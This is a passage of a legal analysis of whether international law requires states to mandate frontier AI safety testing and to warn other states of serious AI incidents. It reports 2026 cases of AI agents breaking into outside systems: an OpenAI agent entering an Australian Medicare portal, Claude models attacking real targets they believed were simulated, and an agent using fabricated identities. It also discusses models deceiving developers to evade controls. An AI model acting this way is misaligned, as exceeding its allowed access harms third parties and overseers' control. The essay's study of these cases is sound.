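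Country B could avoid that dispute by relying on *Trail Smelter*, which required serious injury to people or property but not a violation of sovereignty. A patient's death is a physical injury, even though its cause travelled through a network. The objection that the leading cases concern physical harm is therefore weakest for the gravest AI risks, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or shut down a power grid. It is much stronger for stolen data or disinformation. Country B would still have to persuade a court that a principle developed for fumes also applies to software.

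States also dispute whether due diligence is binding online, and Kenny concludes from UN reports that states have accepted it only as a voluntary norm. This dispute matters less for AI models that cause harm offline. A government can deny that the duty covers every hacker on its networks and still accept, without contradiction, that it covers a laboratory developing something that could cause a pandemic.

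Legal writing on AI tends to favour applying the duty of due diligence, with some caution. *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed on their territory. *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain* (Yang, 2025) treats due diligence as one of the basic obligations that already apply to military AI. These are only scholars' opinions. Ridings's study may give governments clearer guidance, but the International Law Commission's guide to the project, *Due diligence in international law*, listed the outcome as "work in progress" in May 2026.

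### Is the duty too vague to require a test?

Even if the duty applies, a government might not know what it has to do. "Reasonable measures" could mean months of testing by independent experts, or a questionnaire that the developer fills in itself. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court left each state to decide what an environmental impact assessment should contain. A government that treated AI tests the same way could choose easy ones and say it had complied.

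A vague duty can still require a specific step. In 2015, the International Court of Justice held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road along its border with Nicaragua without first assessing the environmental impact. Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm, but the Court found that the risk of such harm was enough to require an assessment. By analogy, a state that let a company release a highly dangerous AI model without any assessment could be in breach even if the model never hurt anyone.

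The analogy is limited because the Court based the requirement for environmental assessments on state practice as well as the general duty. In *Pulp Mills*, it said that so many states had accepted these assessments that they might now be a requirement of general international law. A court would need to find similar practice among governments that regulate frontier models to give an equally firm answer about AI. Without such practice, a government that ignores severe risks altogether probably still breaches the general duty, but a court could not use that duty to determine which tests a developer must run or what score should stop a release.

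Some proposals call for governments to settle such details by agreement. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, wants a narrow set of binding rules for extreme risks that cross borders, including loss of control over frontier systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply only to systems above a threshold of computing power and capability. Its model is the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed on shared standards for the banks whose failure would endanger the global system and left most other banking rules to each country. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal efforts to regulate AI are urgently needed, given technology leaders' warnings about its dangers. Both positions are compatible with the existence of an older duty. A government could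 accept that it must take reasonable care over AI and still want a more specific rule, so that it knows in advance what reasonable care means and can hold its rivals to the same standard.

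## Can safety testing by AI companies grow into a legal duty?

The general duty of care probably cannot determine which tests an AI developer must run, so a specific testing rule would need state practice of its own. The leading developers already test new models for dangerous abilities before release, and most publish policies explaining how. But they are private companies, and customary law develops from what states do.

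### Why company tests do not count directly

Under conclusion 4(3) of the International Law Commission's guide, company conduct matters only for its effect on states. The United Nations commentary calls this role "stimulating or recording" what states do and accept as law. If a company invents a good test for biological-weapons risks and a ministry later makes it compulsory, the company has stimulated state practice. The company's published results record state practice if they show that a government institute took part in the testing.

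Some scholars would give private actors a larger role in making customary law. Roberts and Sivakumaran (2012), in *Lawmaking by Nonstate Actors*, call their exclusion outdated and hard to justify. They were writing about rebel armies and other armed groups, which must obey laws of war that only states have made. Supporters of including these groups argue that law is more legitimate if those it binds help to make it, and that groups are more likely to follow rules they helped to shape. They can also cite the 1995 *Tadić* case, in which the war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated the conduct of armed groups as having helped to form custom, and a UN commission on Darfur that later took a similar view.

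*The Practice of Non-state Armed Groups* (2022) answers both arguments. States can complain about rules made without them because they are sovereign, but international law has never needed armed groups' consent to bind them. The evidence on compliance is also thin. Some Colombian groups have objected that they had no part in making the rules, but Geneva Call, an organisation that persuades armed groups to accept humanitarian standards, had not met one that rejected the standards for this reason. The Yugoslavia tribunal largely went back to looking at states. *How to cope with diversity while preserving unity* concludes that custom can bind very different kinds of actors but would struggle if such different actors also made it. The casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes the whole question as controversial.

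AI companies have a weaker claim than armed groups to a role in making customary law. The laws of war bind armed groups directly, but the candidate testing rule would bind only states, so a developer could not complain that custom had imposed a duty on it without giving it a say. Even Roberts and Sivakumaran would not let armed groups create or change a custom on their own. If company conduct did count, a decision to shorten tests before a product launch would also count.

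Still, private actors sometimes promise more than governments do. The treaty on anti-personnel landmines covers mines designed to explode when a person comes near or touches them, while Geneva Call's pledge for armed groups covers any mine that a person can set off, even if it wasn't designed to work that way. In 2024, AI companies also made a promise that few national laws match even now.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

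On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Zhipu from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measured the risks of its most advanced models, which severe risks it considered intolerable, and how it would stay below those thresholds. If it could not stay below them, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in early 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that the companies would assess risks at every stage of a model's life.

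Britain and South Korea had secured these promises, so their reactions are the part that could matter for custom. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the agreement set "a precedent for global standards on AI safety". The Korean science minister, Lee Jong-ho, expected the commitments to become "a best practice in the global AI industry ecosystem". Neither said that international law required anything. Praising a voluntary promise shows that a government wants companies to test, but not that it accepts a legal duty to make them do so.

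Governments also issued statements. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union affirmed that developers of frontier AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through testing. In Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union adopted a ministerial statement, without China. According to the law firm Freshfields, its main ambition was to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, such as a model that helps someone acquire biological weapons or that can evade human oversight. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. In these texts, governments discussed what developers should do and what governments hoped to work out together, but they did not say that they owed one another a duty to have models tested.

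### Promises that companies can rewrite

Anthropic published the first major framework of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. Both companies tied their precautions to test results, so that a model with more dangerous abilities would need stronger safeguards. But the companies can change these policies themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, as The Next Web noted in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

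Testing continued after both changes, but they show why company habits are a poor basis for a rule. A developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose its lead, so its restraint depends partly on theirs. If Britain or South Korea had responded to Anthropic's decision by protesting that the United States had a legal duty to hold the company to its word, that would have been evidence for a customary rule. Instead, the public criticism that The Next Web described came from researchers and other private people.

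### Governments as testers

Testing by a government institute is state conduct, unlike testing by a private company. Britain set up the first such institute in November 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), the institute assesses what frontier models can do, tries to break their safeguards, and runs "human uplift" tests, which measure how much more a person can achieve with a model than without it.

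The institute has no statutory mandate. Companies choose which models to submit, and the institute cannot require them to change a model. These limits are typical of evaluation bodies. Schwab and colleagues found such bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions they studied, and only the European Union's AI Office had the power to act on its findings.

A practice does not create customary law if states feel legally free to stop it, and Britain could close its AI Security Institute next year without any other government claiming that it had broken international law. Such institutes may still help bring about a legal duty by developing tests that legislators could later make compulsory.

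### What the main laws require

Legislation is more promising evidence, because it can require developers to test rather than only encourage them to. But the main measures have much less in common than their publicity suggests.

| Measure | Date | Developers covered | What it requires on testing | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force August 2024; duties on models from August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing, and reduce systemic risks | Yes |
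| California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a policy for assessing catastrophic risk; publish summaries of the results | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework | Yes, once in effect |
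| Illinois's SB 315 | Signed July 2026; takes effect January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028 | Yes, once in effect |
| US executive order | June 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | Give the government access up to 30 days before release | No |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI | In force August 2023 | Public services able to shape opinion or mobilise people | Carry out a security assessment | Yes |
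| South Korea's Framework Act | In force January 2026 | AI businesses, with extra duties for the largest models | Identify, assess and reduce risks | Yes |
| British AI Security Institute | Since November 2023 | Companies that submit models | Nothing compulsory | No |

The EU AI Act comes closest to the candidate rule. It requires every provider of a systemic-risk model sold in the European Union, wherever the company is based, to carry out adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). An accompanying code of practice covers loss of control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and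 nuclear weapons, but Schwab and colleagues point out that it binds only the companies that sign it. They add that even in Europe, developers do not have to bring in outside testers.

California's SB 53 leaves more to the developer. A large company must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own policy, but the law doesn't list required tests or specify a result that would stop a release. New York will also require published safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois was the first American state to pass a law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026). An audit can check whether a company followed its procedures without including any new tests of the model.

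The US government has acted more forcefully than its order suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) explained that the order created a voluntary framework and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Forcing a model off the market is state practice, whatever the government calls the system. But the government used export powers and did not claim to be carrying out an international duty. It was also refusing to release information about the framework, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026), and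 other states cannot accept a practice as law if they do not know what it is.

China has required assessments for longer than the European Union, but mainly to address a different danger, unlawful content. Under a technical standard that accompanies its measures, providers should keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, most of them meant to catch politically forbidden, discriminatory or otherwise unlawful answers. The measures do not apply to a model that a company never offers to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore meet the core Chinese requirements without finding out whether its model helps people make weapons.

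South Korea is harder to classify. Schwab and colleagues count Article 30 of its Framework Act among the binding provisions that apply to model developers, but they write in their abstract that no jurisdiction outside the European Union imposes a binding evaluation duty on developers. The article's wording may explain the discrepancy, because it directs businesses offering high-impact AI only to make efforts to obtain verification or certification beforehand. A separate duty to assess risks applies to the largest models. The Act does not name biological weapons, loss of control or any other catastrophic risk.

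### How the picture looks beyond the leading powers

Schwab and colleagues examined jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets or regulators. They covered 20, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the European Union, which they counted as one. They did not cover the United States, China, or military and security rules.

Researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI across 16 jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law. Four of those six required someone to carry out an evaluation. By the researchers' count, two of the four applied to the company that built the model, one in the European Union and one in South Korea, though the South Korean one counts only if Article 30 qualifies. Of the other two, one required the European Commission to assess systems itself, and the other required audits of AI used by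 Brazilian courts.

The provisions also differ in content. Ninety of the 136 allow or require self-assessment, while 30 provide for assessment by an independent third party. Slightly more provisions apply to organisations that use AI than to those that supply it. Twenty-one include safety testing, usually without setting a threshold or defining failure. Only two include tests of whether a model gives people dangerous new abilities: the European code of practice and the British institute's description of its methods.

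The survey is a working paper with a deliberately chosen sample, and its categories come partly from European law, which favours the European Union in any comparison. One long document can also account for many provisions. But the survey found only six binding provisions, and even a more generous count would not show a widespread practice.

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have bills that would impose evaluation duties, although two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect their country's bill to pass in its present form. Companies can also face more pressure than formal law imposes. A Japanese interviewee said that businesses take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Such guidance can count as state practice if it produces consistent conduct, but it shows only that companies feel bound by the ministry, which may not itself feel bound by anyone.

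### Do these measures amount to one practice?

The candidate rule has four parts: states must ensure that testing happens, and the testing must cover frontier models, look for severe risks, and take place before release. Among laws at the national level or above, the EU AI Act contains all four, at least in substance. South Korea requires risk assessment but does not specify severe risks. Britain tests for severe risks, but the testing is voluntary. China requires providers to carry out assessments, but mostly for other risks. The US federal government has a voluntary system with pre-release access, and the binding US laws come only from individual US states, which count for less in forming customary law.

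The European Union's AI Act could also make the practice look widespread, because this single regulation applies in all 27 member states. Under the United Nations commentary, the practice of an international organisation may count, most clearly where members have given it exclusive power over a subject, and it carries more weight the more members support it. At most, the AI Act therefore counts as the practice of 27 states. But all 27 are in one region, and they now apply the Act because the EU treaties oblige them to. The International Court of Justice discounted much of the North Sea evidence for a similar reason.

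A more loosely worded rule would attract more agreement but would allow almost anything. Nearly every government in the table supports some form of risk assessment for powerful AI, so a rule that states must "address the safety of advanced models" would have many more supporters. But a government could satisfy that rule by publishing a questionnaire, so the rule would add nothing to the general duty of care.

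The opposite approach is to look for a narrow area of overlap, such as help with biological weapons. The European code and the British institute both cover it, SB 53 treats it as a catastrophic risk, and governments named it as a concern in Seoul. A custom limited to testing the most capable models for this one danger would avoid many disagreements about fairness, privacy and political speech. China would still need to test for the danger openly, and the US federal government would need to make the tests compulsory, or at least treat them as more than voluntary.

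### Is "frontier model" a stable category?

A customary rule also needs a clear definition of the models it covers. EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. California's definition of a frontier model starts at 10²⁶, so a model between the two thresholds meets only the EU's. The choice of threshold also affects which countries count as having a frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues use California's and therefore place France and Canada, where Mistral and Cohere are based, among the countries without one.

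Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that any threshold based on computing power goes out of date. As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models, including those of small companies that can't afford the paperwork. It can also miss dangerous models, because developers learned to improve models greatly with further training after the main run. Some of the resulting "reasoning" models were plainly at the frontier but fell below thresholds written earlier. Companies also update their models almost weekly, so it is unclear when a tested model has become a new one.

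His alternative is to regulate the leading companies and all their models, including those they use only internally. SB 53 and the RAISE Act go partway toward this by using revenue to decide which companies have the fullest duties. This approach would make a customary rule easier to apply to familiar companies, but a small laboratory that built an exceptionally dangerous model could escape the rule unless it also applied to models based on their capabilities.

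A customary rule can apply to a category whose boundary changes over time. The 1958 Geneva Convention defined the continental shelf as the seabed to a depth of 200 metres, or beyond that to wherever the depth allowed exploitation of its resources. The area covered by the second part of that definition grew as drilling improved, yet the basic right to the shelf still became custom. States later replaced the definition because it was too uncertain. A duty covering "the most capable models at the time" could work in the same way, though there would be more disputes over models near the threshold. Governments' differing thresholds are therefore a smaller obstacle than the differences in what they require for the models covered.

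### Has any state said that international law requires testing?

No government appears to have said publicly that international law requires safety testing. The existing testing laws have domestic explanations. The European Union based the AI Act mainly on its power to regulate its internal market, and California cannot make binding commitments to other countries on behalf of the United States. An American executive order disclaims a licensing requirement even within the United States, so it is poor evidence that the US government believes it owes other countries one.

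Legislation could still become evidence of *opinio juris* if a government explained that customary international law required it. According to the United Nations commentary, how officials apply a law can also matter more than its text. If the European Commission blocked an American model and the US government replied that the developer had already passed adequate tests, both sides would be treating testing as the relevant standard. But they would be arguing about EU law unless one of them said that states in general must have such models tested.

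Scholars have gone further than governments. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues for an international obligation to regulate AI. It relies on the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should act against a serious or irreversible danger without waiting for scientific certainty. The principle suits frontier AI because the worst outcomes are uncertain and waiting for proof might be disastrous. If it were customary law and extended to AI, governments would already have a legal reason to require tests, and their testing laws could begin to be evidence that they were following the principle.

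The legal status of the precautionary principle is disputed, as *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* acknowledges. Some scholars have argued since the 1990s that it has become customary law. In 1998, the World Trade Organization's appeal body said that, at least outside environmental law, the principle still awaited "authoritative formulation". A trade panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as general or customary law. A European court has extended the principle from the environment to health and consumer safety, but only as part of EU law. Even if the principle binds all states, it probably requires them to take a danger seriously without specifying a test before release.

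Current evidence does not establish either element of customary international law. State practice is too limited, and there is even less evidence that states believe international law requires it. If 50 more countries copied the EU AI Act, the practice would be widespread, but none of them would have stated that international law required it.

### Could testing spread without becoming custom?

A rival account holds that custom matters little here because the rules develop mainly through national legislation. Engineers, companies and campaign groups write principles, national legislatures turn some of them into law, and other legislatures copy those laws. On this view, international law later records what countries have already agreed at home.

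The early history of the EU AI Act partly supports the idea that voluntary standards can grow into law. Professional bodies and private groups had called for AI to be transparent, robust and free of bias before the European Commission proposed binding rules on those subjects in April 2021. But the EU's duty to maintain a risk-management system for high-risk AI had no clear precedent in the earlier ethical principles. Safety frameworks are a stronger example. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, 16 companies promised to have them in 2024, California made them compulsory for large developers in 2025, and New York and Illinois followed. Each step was public, though the order of events does not prove that one caused the next.

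Companies sometimes follow European standards everywhere because it is cheaper than maintaining separate products, which lawyers call the Brussels Effect. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this works for AI. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model worldwide and prepare the demanding paperwork only for Europe. The other side answers that the safety measures in the European code mostly apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market is expensive, so the code becomes a worldwide minimum for the companies that sign it.

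For testing, the second argument is stronger, at least while developers release the same model everywhere. A test for biological-weapons risks that OpenAI runs to satisfy EU regulators also provides information about the model people use in Nairobi. A company can vary safeguards between markets more easily than test results, and it could withhold a model from Europe altogether. A developer with no European customers would not face pressure from EU regulators.

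If national laws and markets lead every major developer to test its models, most of the safety benefit might come without a rule of customary international law. But states would then have no customary duty to each other to require testing, so a legislature that repealed its testing law would not have to justify the repeal to other countries on that basis. This could matter most when a government wanted its companies to move faster than a rival's.

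The two processes can also be stages of one development. Environmental impact assessment began largely as domestic law, with an American statute that took effect in 1970. Many other countries copied it, and governments then included the idea in international texts such as a 1991 European treaty and the 1992 Rio Declaration. By 2010, 40 years after the American statute took effect, assessment was accepted widely enough for the International Court of Justice to rely on that acceptance in *Pulp Mills*. Governments had helped by describing assessment as something states should do for their neighbours. AI testing laws have so far followed the first part of this pattern, but governments still justify them almost entirely as protection for their own people and markets.

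## Is a duty to disclose serious AI incidents forming?

"Disclosure" can mean three things. A company may report an incident to a regulator, usually because a statute requires it. A company may also publish an account of the incident or confirm it to a journalist. Finally, a government may warn another government. The candidate disclosure rule concerns only warnings between governments. Company reports matter indirectly, because a government can only warn others about incidents it knows of.

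### What companies must tell regulators

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable public authority |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours | A state office |
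| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" involving a model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets limits of two to 15 days | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

California's definition is narrow. It covers deaths and injuries caused by losing control of a model, or by someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such deception.

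The definition doesn't depend on where the victims live, so a death in Melbourne would count. The statute allows the reports to be shared afterwards with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments. California may tell the federal government about the death, but the law doesn't require it to, nor does it require the federal government to tell Australia.

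New York will give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a serious incident, according to the trade publication The Paypers. A state office would get the report sooner, but the shorter deadline alone would not get it to a foreign government.

Fortune (2026) gave the EU's reporting deadlines as 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents. These figures come from the code of practice, as Article 55 of the AI Act sets no number. The Act defines a serious incident by the type of harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It allows but doesn't require the European Commission to share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it.

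In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had reported an incident in which its agents hijacked a German wiki. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the deadline. Fortune overlooked California's law when it wrote that no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, although that law probably would not have covered a hijacked wiki that injured nobody.

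### The older duty to warn other states

International law on warnings between governments is much older than any AI statute. In *Corfu Channel*, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible partly because it had failed to warn ships about mines. The International Law Commission set out a more detailed duty in its 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities. The articles apply to lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another state "through their physical consequences". They cover a small chance of disaster as well as a high chance of lesser harm.

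The articles require notification both before an activity begins and after something goes wrong. Under Article 8, a government that finds a risk of significant harm abroad must notify the states likely to be affected and wait up to six months for their reply before deciding whether to authorise the activity. Leading AI developers often release several models in that time, so governments are unlikely to accept this procedure for AI.

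Article 17, on emergencies, is much closer to the candidate rule. It requires the state where the danger originates to notify the states likely to be affected "without delay", by the fastest means it has, and to give them all the relevant information available. Article 14 allows a government to withhold information vital to national security or to protecting industrial secrets, but it must still share as much as it can. A government could comply by warning a neighbouring state that an AI agent was attacking that state's hospitals, without describing how the model was built.

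The articles are not a treaty, though the UN General Assembly commended them to governments in 2007. They combine existing law with the Commission's own proposals. The duty to warn has better support than some of the articles' other duties. The 1992 Rio Declaration provides that states "shall immediately notify" other states of emergencies likely to cause sudden damage to those states' environment. Treaties on rivers, marine pollution and industrial accidents contain similar duties. In its 2015 judgment on Costa Rica's border road, the International Court of Justice held that a government whose assessment confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm must notify and consult its neighbour.

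Nearly all of this support comes from environmental law, and the phrase "physical consequences" makes that support harder to extend to AI. The phrase probably covers an AI agent shutting down a power grid in winter but not one copying files. The Commission included it mainly to exclude harm from economic policy, so it doesn't settle whether damage done through a computer network counts.

### Chernobyl and the 1986 treaty

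A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, radiation set off an alarm at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Swedish officials traced the radiation to the Soviet Union. The Soviet government acknowledged the accident that evening.

On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. It entered into force on 27 October. If an accident under a state's jurisdiction could spread dangerous radiation across a border, the state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the agency, and say what happened, when and where. The duty also covers accidents at privately run plants.

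There is a good case that the treaty only wrote down a duty that states already accepted. On 5 May 1986, the G7 leaders declared in Tokyo that every country was responsible for promptly providing full information about nuclear accidents, particularly those that might affect other countries. They accepted this responsibility themselves and said the Soviet Union had not met it. The atomic agency had also issued non-binding guidelines in 1985, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

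But no affected government brought a formal legal claim against the Soviet Union, although the fallout contaminated food across Europe. This is weaker evidence against an existing duty than it looks, because no court clearly had jurisdiction and Western governments with reactors of their own had reason to avoid a precedent on liability. The convention itself is better evidence, because it made notification of accidents involving nuclear weapons voluntary. States would have had difficulty justifying that exception if they had already accepted a general duty to warn one another of any serious radioactive danger.

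The most plausible explanation is that governments already accepted a general duty to warn neighbours of a grave danger they knew about, but disagreed or were unsure about which accidents triggered it and how quickly they had to act. The convention settled those details for reactors. Its quick adoption is therefore evidence that a general duty to warn existed before 1986, but not that custom set a specific deadline.

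Such a treaty may be slower to arrive for AI because AI incidents can be easier to hide. Radiation from Chernobyl set off alarms in other countries within days, so the Soviet Union could not keep the accident secret. But an AI agent can break into a foreign server and go unnoticed by the server's owner for months.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

In 2026, an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia administers. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

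Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs much of what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. In Australian time, the main events were:

- 19 June: The agent gets into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. It was still 18 June in California, which is the date the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later gave.
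- 12 August: By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, following a review of billions of earlier agent runs.
- 10 September: OpenAI emails an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- 11 September: Staff find the email during a daily check.
- 15 September: Services Australia confirms the security flaw and informs the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency.
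- 19 September: The prime minister's office, the cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute have now learned of the breach, nine days after the email.
- 22 September: Services Australia contacts OpenAI for details for the first time.
- 24 September: Albanese announces the breach.

OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. It later said it had wanted to give agencies a complete account but should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the company's statement and press reports. The post also says the agent reached four government systems in all. It cites a *Guardian* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention the breach when he met Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, in September, before the breach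 became public.

Counted from 12 August, New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and California's 15-day deadline on 27 August. But New York's law was not yet in force, and California's covers a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and created a small test file on the server.

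### Did the United States know?

The published accounts do not establish whether the US government knew about the breach before Australia did. The Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* finds no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion, but Washington could have known about it without ordering it. OpenAI's email does not show that Washington knew either, because the company wrote directly to the agency its agent had hacked and nothing indicates that it was writing on behalf of the United States.

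OpenAI did not find out about its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face until a week later, according to Fortune (2026). Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar then asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. In a letter to Altman, Casar (2026) called its reply of 31 August "insufficient". When it sent that reply, OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for at least 19 days.

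If the candidate rule applied only to incidents a government knew about, Australia would have to prove that some part of the US government knew. If the rule also required governments to set up reasonable means of finding out, Australia could argue that a country with several of the world's leading AI developers should make them report attacks on foreign governments. The United States had no such federal requirement in June. Under either version, the United States could reply, probably successfully, that the breach was too minor for the rule to apply because it neither caused nor threatened serious harm.

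### Australia complained to the company

Albanese spoke to Altman about the matter, but no public statement that has attracted attention shows him raising it with the US government. At a press conference in New York, he said he had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman and called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026). He wanted urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to involve the federal police. *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says* (Combs, 2026) reported his warning to the company. Criminal charges against OpenAI would rest on national law, so they would be little evidence of what the United States owed Australia.

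In New York for the UN General Assembly, he called for countries to cooperate on AI and raised the breakdown of international rules, according to Global Issues' *Australia urges global cooperation on climate, AI checks and international law* (2026). Calling for cooperation does not amount to alleging a breach, and Australia does not appear to have publicly accused the United States of violating international law.

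Australia would have had some difficulty doing so under its own published views. In its 2017 position on international law in cyberspace, it wrote that a state aware of an internationally wrongful act coming from its territory should take reasonable steps, if it can, to stop the act. The agent had finished by the time anyone is known to have noticed the Medicare breach, and a private company's hack is not normally an internationally wrongful act. Australia may also have had diplomatic reasons to stay quiet, since the United States is its closest military ally.

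The government turned to domestic legislation instead. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the third recommendation, that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters story, presented mandatory reporting as already decided. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". Australia would learn more about what companies do through these measures, but it is still unclear whether it would then warn other countries.

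American officials responded similarly to the Hugging Face breach. In August, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes, and asked it to preserve its records.

### What other companies and one government disclosed

Anthropic's models, like OpenAI's, attacked outside systems in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The Lowy Institute describes an attack that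 continued for hours after Anthropic's logs showed that the target was out of bounds.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, CNN reported in August. The Indian Express reported in September that Google had confirmed a similar case, in which Gemini broke into three companies. Anthropic published an assessment that gives outsiders more information about why its models misbehaved than a bare confirmation would. But all three companies chose what to disclose and when, so outsiders cannot tell how many other incidents they have kept private.

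An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute is more relevant to custom, because the institute is part of the government. Lowenstein Sandler's *For the General Counsel*, a law firm's comparison of the year's disclosures, explains that the institute had deliberately given an agent internet access and switched off the developer's cybersecurity filters to measure the most it could do. The incident involved fabricated identities, and GitHub, an American software platform, reportedly confirmed a violation of its terms. The institute reported that no agent had escaped its secure test environment, but that it could not yet establish when the agent understood it was acting in the real world.

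Britain revealed a problem that its own agency had caused, despite the embarrassment. But publishing an account is different from warning a particular government, and Britain is not known to have said that international law required either. The harm was also far below the level the candidate rule would cover.

### Is this closer to law than testing?

A duty to disclose the gravest AI incidents is closer to being law than a duty to test AI systems. Suppose a government knows that an AI agent on its territory is disabling hospitals in another country, and says nothing. The other country could rely on *Corfu Channel*, the Commission's emergency provision and decades of treaties that require warnings of other dangers. If these cover harm done through software, that country would not need to prove a new custom about AI. The older law is much less specific about a government that lets a company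 skip a particular safety test.

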